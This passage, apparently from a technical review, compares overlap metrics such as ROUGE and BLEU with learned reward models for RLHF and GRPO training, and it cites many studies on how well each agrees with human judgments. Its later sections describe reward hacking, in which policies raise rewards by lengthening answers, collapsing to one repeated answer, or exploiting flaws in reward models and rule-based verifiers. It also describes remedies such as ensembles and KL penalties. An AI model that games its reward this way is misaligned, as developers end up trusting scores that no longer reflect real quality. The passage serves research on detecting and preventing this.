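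How often people agree depends on which summaries they compare. Researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time when comparing an SFT model's summary with the human reference, but only about 65 per cent of the time when comparing two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two extreme examples from the same data. Twenty-two labelers split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

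A reward can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose a share m of labelers would choose the more popular summary in a pair. Two labelers picked at random then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², but a reward that always ranks the more popular summary first agrees with a random labeler with probability m. Across Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labelers agreed 72 per cent of the time. If m were the same for every pair, it would be 0.83. If labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, m would average 0.72. A reward that always ranked the more popular summary first would therefore agree with a single labeler between 72 and 83 per cent of the time.

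### Overlap with a single reference

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 summaries, four written by machines and one by a human for each of 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers rated each summary. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the average rating. BLEU reached 0.31, as did METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts word stems and synonyms as matches. A reward trained on the ratings reached 0.51 on held-out summaries, without access to a reference summary.

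They also measured what share of the summaries that a reward scored as good were rated good by the workers, meaning at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and among the top two of the five. The share was 39 per cent for ROUGE-L and 56 per cent for the learned reward. The text encoder mattered as well as the ratings. The best reward used BERT, a pretrained language model, as its encoder. With an older kind of encoder, the same ratings produced a correlation of about 0.32, hardly better than BLEU's.

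ROUGE earned its reputation by ranking whole summarising systems, which is easier than ranking single summaries. Its scores rank systems reliably when averaged over many documents, as Böhm and colleagues acknowledge, because errors on single summaries tend to cancel out. An algorithm such as GRPO uses rewards to compare several answers to one prompt, so a single error can push the policy the wrong way.

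Stiennon and colleagues took both summaries in each pair from the same model, so a reward could not score well just by favouring the better model. The table shows how often each measure agrees with labelers. "Length" means always choosing the longer summary.

| Source of both summaries | Length | ROUGE | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3B SFT model | 54.4% | 57.7% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
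| Reddit posts, 6.7B SFT model | 56.9% | 56.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B RLHF policy | 55.8% | 49.9% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| News articles, 6.7B SFT model | 62.4% | 55.2% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The larger reward model agrees with a labeler about as often as another labeler does, even on news articles, which were not in its training data. ROUGE does no better than the length rule in three of the four rows. The third row matters most for training because it covers summaries from a policy that RLHF has already improved. People find these summaries harder to choose between, and the reward model's agreement rate falls along with theirs, but ROUGE's drops to chance. ROUGE would therefore stop guiding a policy trained on it once the policy began to write well.

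The reward model also detected errors like the one in the roommate example, where a false summary kept most of the right words. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B model scored the original higher about 97 per cent of the time.

The references are partly at fault, because an overlap score rewards a policy for reproducing their flaws. The references for the news articles are the highlights printed on the news sites. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. In the 20 cases the team examined where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the references omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

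Learned rewards likewise depend on the comparisons they are trained on. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Which comparisons are used can matter more than how many. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from the same set, and checked their scores against experts' ratings of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1. The table shows three of the four models beside ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

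| Reward | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most disputed pairs | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Trained on random pairs | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Trained on a balanced range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The reward model trained on disputed pairs did worse than ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, on every quality. The one trained on a balanced range of pairs predicted labelers' choices most accurately, but it tracked factual consistency less well than ROUGE-1 did. A reward model can therefore agree well with human preferences and still be weak on a quality that labelers do not always check.

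### Human verdicts after training

A reward that agrees well with human ratings of existing texts may still produce poor results when a policy is trained to maximise it. Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a summariser twice, once with ROUGE and once with their learned reward, and three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The summaries from the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for those from ROUGE, and were rated higher on 15 articles and lower on 3, although their ROUGE scores were lower. The sample is small, and the reward affected only which sentences the system selected, because a separate, fixed model rephrased them. A second evaluation, of systems that only extract sentences, also favoured the learned reward, but those systems differed in more than the reward.

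Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare the rewards without any training. The SFT model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, a reward picked the highest-scoring one, and labelers compared it with the human reference. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference in scale between ROUGE and a reward model cannot affect the result. It is also possible to calculate how far selection moves the output from the SFT model:

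KL divergence = log N − (N − 1) / N

For N = 2,048 this is about 6.6. Quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower preference rate with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models tested. ROUGE had a large advantage in this test because it used the human summary of each post, while the reward models had only the post.

People clearly preferred the summaries from the policies trained on human feedback to those from the SFT models, even though these policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE. A benchmark that ranked the finished models by ROUGE would therefore not have shown the improvement.

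*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller advantage for the learned reward. It introduced RL4LMs, a library for training language models on almost any reward, and an accompanying set of tasks. In one task, the model must write a sensible sentence that uses a given list of concepts. Crowd workers compared sentences from a policy trained on METEOR with sentences from one trained on a reward model. They chose the reward-model policy's sentence 682 times and the METEOR policy's 587 times.

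That is 54 per cent of the choices, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01) but one of little practical importance. The reward model was trained on only 417 pairs, and the annotators often disagreed about them. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The task also suits an overlap score better than summarising does, because every good answer must contain the same few concepts.

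### Overlap with strong references

Chang and colleagues re-examined the question with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sampled about 900 votes, excluding ties. The prompts had no reference answers, so the team used several language models to write some. They counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as the one the metric ranked first.

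| Measure | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| 27B reward model | 77.6% |

In the paper's introduction, the figure for the 27B model is 75.6 per cent, which would put it below the 8B model. With about 900 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly ±3 points, so BLEU's lead over the length rule is reliable, but the size of the gap between BLEU and the reward models is uncertain.

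These rates are much higher than ROUGE's 57 per cent on Reddit summaries, partly because the pairs are easier. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, one of which may be plainly stronger, and even the length rule does well. It is fairer to compare the gaps within each study. On summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' smaller SFT model, ROUGE was 3 points better than the length rule and 13 points worse than the best reward model. In Chang and colleagues' test, BLEU was 9 points better than the length rule and only 3 points worse than the best reward model, so something besides easier pairs must have helped BLEU.

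Agreement with users depended much more on the quality of the reference than on the choice between BLEU and ROUGE. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, ROUGE-L agreed with users about as often as BLEU. One reference from Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4o gave more than 72 per cent agreement, whereas one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9 per cent, which was lower than the length rule's agreement.

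In one example, the prompt asks for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. Claude's reference gives 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The answer that shares the headings and the figure 6.1 scores higher, so matching the words here also rewards the right fact and format. If a weak model wrote the reference, it might contain a wrong figure, and answers that repeated it would score higher.

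BLEU also agreed less with users when a reference model's texts differed more in length from the answers (a correlation of −0.78). References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, and with one of them as the reference, BLEU's agreement with users was only 69.5 per cent. Claude's references were 1.6 times as long as the answers.

Agreement also rose as the team added references, but their test didn't separate the number of references from their quality. The first two came from Gemini and DeepSeek, the third from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the fourth from Claude, one of the best single sources. Some of the rise may therefore come from adding a better reference. Going from one good reference to five raised agreement by about 2 points at most.

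BLEU also reflects human preferences when strong models write the reference answers. Companies train models such as Claude and GPT-4o on human feedback, so their answers already reflect what people tend to like, and BLEU measures how close another answer comes to theirs. BLEU's scoring is rule-based, but the model that wrote the reference had already learned from human comparisons.

Agreement also depends on the task. On a larger set of 18,219 votes, with Claude's references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the many ways of writing the same expression, such as "0.5" and "1/2". *Med-U1* (2025), which trains models for medical reasoning, gives a similar example. The reference was a sentence stating that a fetus at term typically weighs about six times as much as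 the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The model answered "6:01", and BLEU gave it 0.01. The team switched to an average of exact match and ROUGE-L.

### Training modern models on each reward

Training on an overlap score raises that score even if quality doesn't improve. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering spoken questions. Each gave the best result on its own measure, usually with worse results on the others. Comparing overlap scores with reward models therefore requires a judge other than the rewards being compared.

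Three teams have run such a comparison with GRPO. Chang and colleagues compared training on BLEU with training on their 8B reward model, averaging results over four benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1-mini. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with a newer 8B reward model and five benchmarks. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares ROUGE-L with a 3B reward model on questions that call for long answers, averaging 185 words, with GPT-4 scoring the results from 1 to 5.

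The table lists their results in that order. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. Chang and colleagues ran it for as many steps as their GRPO runs.

| Starting model | Source of references | Start | Imitation | Overlap reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | People and AI models | 34.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
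| Qwen2.5-3B | People and AI models | 30.1 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | People and AI models | 29.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o-mini | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reddit, web texts, an older GPT model | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 | 3.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Reddit, web texts, an older GPT model | 3.21 | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.79 |

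The reward model scores higher in six of the seven rows. The exception is Llama, where BLEU leads by 0.6, a smaller difference than a new random seed can easily cause. The reward model may have suited Llama badly. When Chang and colleagues repeated that run on the prompts the reward model had scored as hardest, the average fell to 27.8, below the starting model.

The policy clearly learns something from BLEU, since with random numbers as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B improved only slightly, to 35.3, and the 3B model got worse. But in the first five rows, training on BLEU beats plain imitation of the references only once, by 0.1. Rewarding word overlap moves the policy towards the references more slowly than imitation does, and it requires many samples per prompt. A developer who already has good references therefore gains little from reinforcement learning with BLEU, apart from some qualities that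 the averages do not show. For instance, Chang and colleagues found that their BLEU-trained 7B model made more factually supported statements than either alternative on two of three question sets.

In the last two rows, the references were worse than the policy. Li et al. started from models that had already been through Qwen's own instruction training, and their references included Reddit answers and text from an older OpenAI model. Imitating these references lowered the 3B model's score by a full point on GPT-4's scale. Training with ROUGE-L also lowered both models' scores, though by less. Chang et al. and Jiang et al. started from base models that had little practice in answering prompts, so almost any competent reference was an improvement.

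GPT-4's scores may overstate how well the reward model did in these rows, because model judges often favour long answers. Li and colleagues also had people rate the outputs and found that the policies trained on the 3B reward model tended to ramble. A learned reward still ranked above the overlap scores in their human ratings.

BLEU trails the reward model by 1 to 2 points in Chang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen models and by 5 to 6 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the same models. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference between these gaps. Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores, while Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues got an average of 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest. BLEU may need hard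 prompts because the policy's answers there still differ from the reference in ways that matter. Once an answer is broadly right, the remaining differences in wording have little to do with quality.

More references did not help in training, although they had helped with existing texts. With the same 1,000 hard prompts, a policy trained on the dataset's own references, one per prompt and about half written by people, averaged 45.3, while one trained on five references per prompt averaged 44.2. A policy trained on Gemini's long references alone averaged 34.6, close to the model's score before training.

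All of these scores come from model judges or automatic checks. Chang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which two co-authors who had not seen any outputs compared the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B policies on 120 prompts. One judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good on 67.5 per cent of prompts, and the other on 52.5 per cent. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two policies are equally good.

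This measure favours BLEU because "at least as good" includes ties. Two equally good policies would each be expected to score 50 per cent plus half the percentage of ties. The second annotator preferred the reward-model policy on 47.5 per cent of prompts, so if that annotator judged more than 5 per cent of the pairs to be ties, the reward model won more often than BLEU did. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other. On the 63 prompts where both had a clear preference, their Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. The evaluation rules out a severe failure of the BLEU policy, such as unreadable text full of matching phrases, but it can't show whether that policy is slightly worse than the reward-model policy or equally good.

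### Better ways to compare an answer with a reference

BLEU and ROUGE give every word the same weight, and designers can change that without training a reward model. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to list the key points of each reference and to pick out a few keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15 per cent of the reference. During training, a program finds them in the policy's answer and computes, for each key point,

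score = LCS / max(number of keywords in the reference, number in the answer)

where LCS is the longest common subsequence of the two keyword lists. The content reward is the average over all key points. GPT-4o-mini also writes short checks on style, such as length and formatting, and the total reward is the average of content and style.

The content score removes the false summary's advantage in the roommate example. Suppose the keywords are "without paying", "rent" and "sue", all belonging to one key point. The false summary ("left after paying rent … thank him") contains only "rent", so it scores 1/3. The true summary also scores 1/3, because "still owes me rent" does not match "without paying" and "suing" does not match "sue". ROUGE-L scored the false summary 0.80 and the true one 0.25, so the tie is an improvement, but the content score still gives no credit for paraphrases.

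With this reward, Jiang and colleagues' 3B model averaged 31.1, up from 28.8 with the reward model, and their 7B model averaged 39.8, up from 37.3. A rule can therefore beat a learned reward in training, at least on these benchmarks. Most of the lead comes from IFEval and FollowBench, where it is 4 to 6 points. These benchmarks test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, and training on style checks prepares a model well for that. The lead is only 1 to 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model chooses the better of two answers. No one has yet asked people to compare the models trained with the two rewards.

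Li and colleagues kept the reference but replaced the counting with a small neural network, PrefBERT. It has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 answers, each with a reference and a quality rating from 1 to 5. Given a reference and a new answer, it outputs a score between 0 and 1. The 3B policy trained with PrefBERT scored 3.98 on GPT-4's scale, almost the same as the 3.99 achieved with a reward model twenty times PrefBERT's size. With ROUGE-L and the same references, the policy scored 3.37. The references were poor examples to imitate, but they evidently contained information about what a good answer should cover that a count of shared words did not capture.

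Other teams working on open-ended tasks have made similar choices. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on writing peer reviews, rejects BLEU and ROUGE as surface matching. Its reward includes a 7B learned model that scores each review against a reference. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), on machine translation, the task BLEU was invented for, trains on model judges and COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Its policy gets lower BLEU scores than supervised baselines, which the paper attributes partly to BLEU giving valid paraphrases too little credit.

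## How does training exploit a learned reward model?

Learned reward models agree with people more often than overlap scores do, but they become less reliable as training changes the policy's answers. If training continues long enough, the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, and eventually the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It often comes from reward hacking, in which the policy raises the training reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal.

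### Why the scores fail on new answers

A reward model learns any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers in its training pairs, most of which come from the SFT model or an early policy. Some of these features make an answer better, while others only correlate with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If the longer answer in each training pair is always the better one, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The SFT model rarely writes extremely long answers, so the data contain no comparisons that would correct this error.

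Among the answers the policy samples for a prompt, the reward model gives the longer ones slightly higher scores, so the update makes answers like them more likely. The next batch is longer on average, and the process repeats. Eventually a typical answer is longer than nearly anything the labelers saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score it.

Some errors in a learned reward model do more harm than others. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's mean. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore assume that reward hacking often begins when an error lifts a bad answer above that mean.

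In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a prompt has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The SFT model writes each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the value of an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Labelers would rarely notice this error, because only 4 per cent of random pairs from the SFT model include the third answer.

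The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), gives the best policy for each weight β of the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty has these effects:

| Policy | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

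At first the policy mostly moves from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Further optimisation moves it to the third. The average reward rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the change.

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons does not reveal such errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same TL;DR comparisons, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time, and they disagreed more as RLHF changed the policy. The comparisons did not determine how to score unfamiliar summaries, so the models scored them differently.

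### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge answers from many stages of many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

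The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-N curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which that gain shrinks, not the weight of the KL penalty. The curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then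 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, choosing the highest-scoring answers partly selects for noise that happens to be high. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises only half as much as the proxy's score, which limits α. Such noise cannot make the gold score fall, so the team attributes the decline, and most of β, to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers.

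An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N does no harm if the proxy is wrong by the same amount on every answer. Harm depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the proxy overrates.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

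PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. A benchmark that stopped every algorithm at the same KL divergence could therefore measure one before its gold score peaks and another afterward.

The original experiment found no clean scaling law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. This score grew as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

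Their theory explains why growth is so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If the answers' qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 2M is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and no reward model trained on the comparisons can be expected to find a better one. The 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The theory also implies that the safe KL divergence grows with log M, so a tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by only about 2.3 units. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on trained policies or with human preferences.

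The gold-reward method measures only the gap between two reward models. If labelers favor answers that merely look good, the gold reward has the same error, and a policy that exploits that error appears to improve.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain in ordinary RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forums (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). They then grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group must come mainly from something other than length.

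They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target between 120 and 250. As a further control, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each result with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts.

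| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is uncertain, because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15 per cent.

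A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the improvement. Annotators' preference for long answers can't fully explain this, even if they have one. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56 per cent of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight sampled answers won only 48 per cent with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 per cent.

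These results weaken the contrast between learned and rule-based rewards. On WebGPT, a one-line rule did about as well as a network trained on 19,600 comparisons. The reward models had learned more than length, since they matched 62, 70 and 80 per cent of the preferences in the three sets, compared with 56, 60 and 63 per cent for always choosing the longer answer. But writing more was an easy way to raise the reward, and PPO trained the model to do it. In a benchmark, a learned reward may therefore act largely as a rule that favours longer answers, while Spangher and colleagues' rule-based reward includes a penalty for length. If two algorithms ranked differently under such rewards, the cause might be how readily each algorithm changes the length of its answers.

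### Current reward models

Larger reward models are less vulnerable to exploitation. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the largest. That first policy's score on Arena-Hard also dropped substantially once the benchmark corrected for style, including length.

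RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, would have given little warning, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 and the 72-billion-parameter model 95.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that very low scores predict poor policies, but that the highest-scoring reward model does not always produce the best policy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap in creative writing. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. They used these verdicts to train policies with online DPO, then rated the policies' stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Reward models that reasoned first were more accurate on existing stories at every size, but they trained a worse policy than those that answered at once in seven of eight matched comparisons.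 In a separate test, a reasoning reward model with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

A weakness of the first comparison is that the gold judge also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family. When a different judge compared the two kinds of policy, those trained by the quick judges won 42 of 80 pairs, close to even. The second comparison avoids some of these problems because both versions of the judge reasoned first. It suggests that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on old answers can lead to a worse policy.

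The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described also occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen 360 steps later, while the proxy's score rose to 72 per cent.

### Mode collapse

A policy can also score well by giving nearly the same answer every time. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, and a benchmark's win rate does not reveal it either.

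Mode collapse can happen even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B, and that the SFT model writes each answer half the time. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/β). Spangher and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 0.3. In this example, the best policy writes A 79 per cent of the time when β is 0.3 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when β is 0.05.

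*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both overrepresent the majority preference in this way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the problem to maximising the average reward, which does not reward the policy for continuing to use several good answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that PPO also reduced variety in summarisation, both among summaries of the same post and across posts.

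### How well the remedies work

**Ensembles.** *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds and combined their scores. One method uses the lowest score. Another uses the mean minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward. In a gold-reward experiment with best-of-N, neither method overoptimised. The final gold score was up to 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the training labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement. A plain mean still overoptimised with the flipped labels, because one very high score can outweigh four sensible ones. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation.

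Ensembles work only to the extent that their members make different errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members removes 40 per cent of the error variance, and adding more members can never remove more than half. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models with different pretraining seeds than from models that shared their pretraining. Even so, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to one long reply that did not answer the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that ensembles remove only independent errors.

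Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families on solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. One of Coste and colleagues' cautious methods might have done better than this plain mean.

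A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from overoptimisation mainly by limiting training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, and it acted much like stopping training early. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model, which reduced performance considerably, but only 0.01 with an ensemble. Raychev and colleagues got their best stories with the weakest penalty they tried, 0.002, and their worst with the strongest, 0.1. The right strength therefore depends on how far the policy can move before the reward model becomes unreliable.

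**Larger reward models** are the remedy with the most consistent support. Raychev and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than a judge the same size as the policy. Wang and colleagues made training with their 7-billion-parameter reward model more stable by giving long answers less weight in the loss and limiting extreme rewards. These changes extended useful training from 350 to 950 steps and raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, these changes were unnecessary, and the policy did slightly better without them or a KL penalty.

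Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to remove length from the score, and none worked on all three datasets. The table gives the average answer length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty in the reward | training failed | training failed | 72, 44% |
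| Preference pairs balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra pairs with an off-topic answer as the loser | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

Balancing worked well on Stack, where the policy wrote much shorter answers and the annotators preferred them. On WebGPT, it left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6 per cent, barely above chance, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing. In all three datasets, the reward models had learned very little from most training pairs. The pairs on which they were most confident were usually those where they scored the longer answer higher, including many that they got wrong.

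Ono and colleagues change the policy update rather than the reward model. They give less weight to answers whose reward would cross the group's mean if the reward model's final layer were slightly different. In gold-reward tests on TL;DR and a set of general instructions, this gave a higher win rate than the alternatives, including an ensemble, in most settings. The method needs only one reward model and no access to the original comparisons, so a benchmark could add it to any policy-gradient method. However, the benchmark would then be testing a modified algorithm, and the original might rank differently.

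## How does training exploit a rule-based reward?

A learned reward model becomes unreliable when training produces answers unlike those in the reward model's own training data. A rule applies the same test to every answer, and developers of reasoning models turned to rules largely for that reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model with rewards that compare a final answer with a stored one or run a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek chose rules because they resist reward hacking. Rules also take little compute to run and need no human labels, and most open reasoning models now depend on them. But a rule is a program that can also have faults, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

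### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A verifier makes a false rejection when it gives a right answer no reward, and a false acceptance when it rewards a wrong one. Suppose the right answer to a probability question is 1/2, and the rule looks for the text "1/2" in the last line. The policy samples eight answers:

| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "1/2", three samples | "0.5", two samples (false rejection) |
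| Wrong answer | "1/2 or 2", one sample (false acceptance) | "2", two samples |

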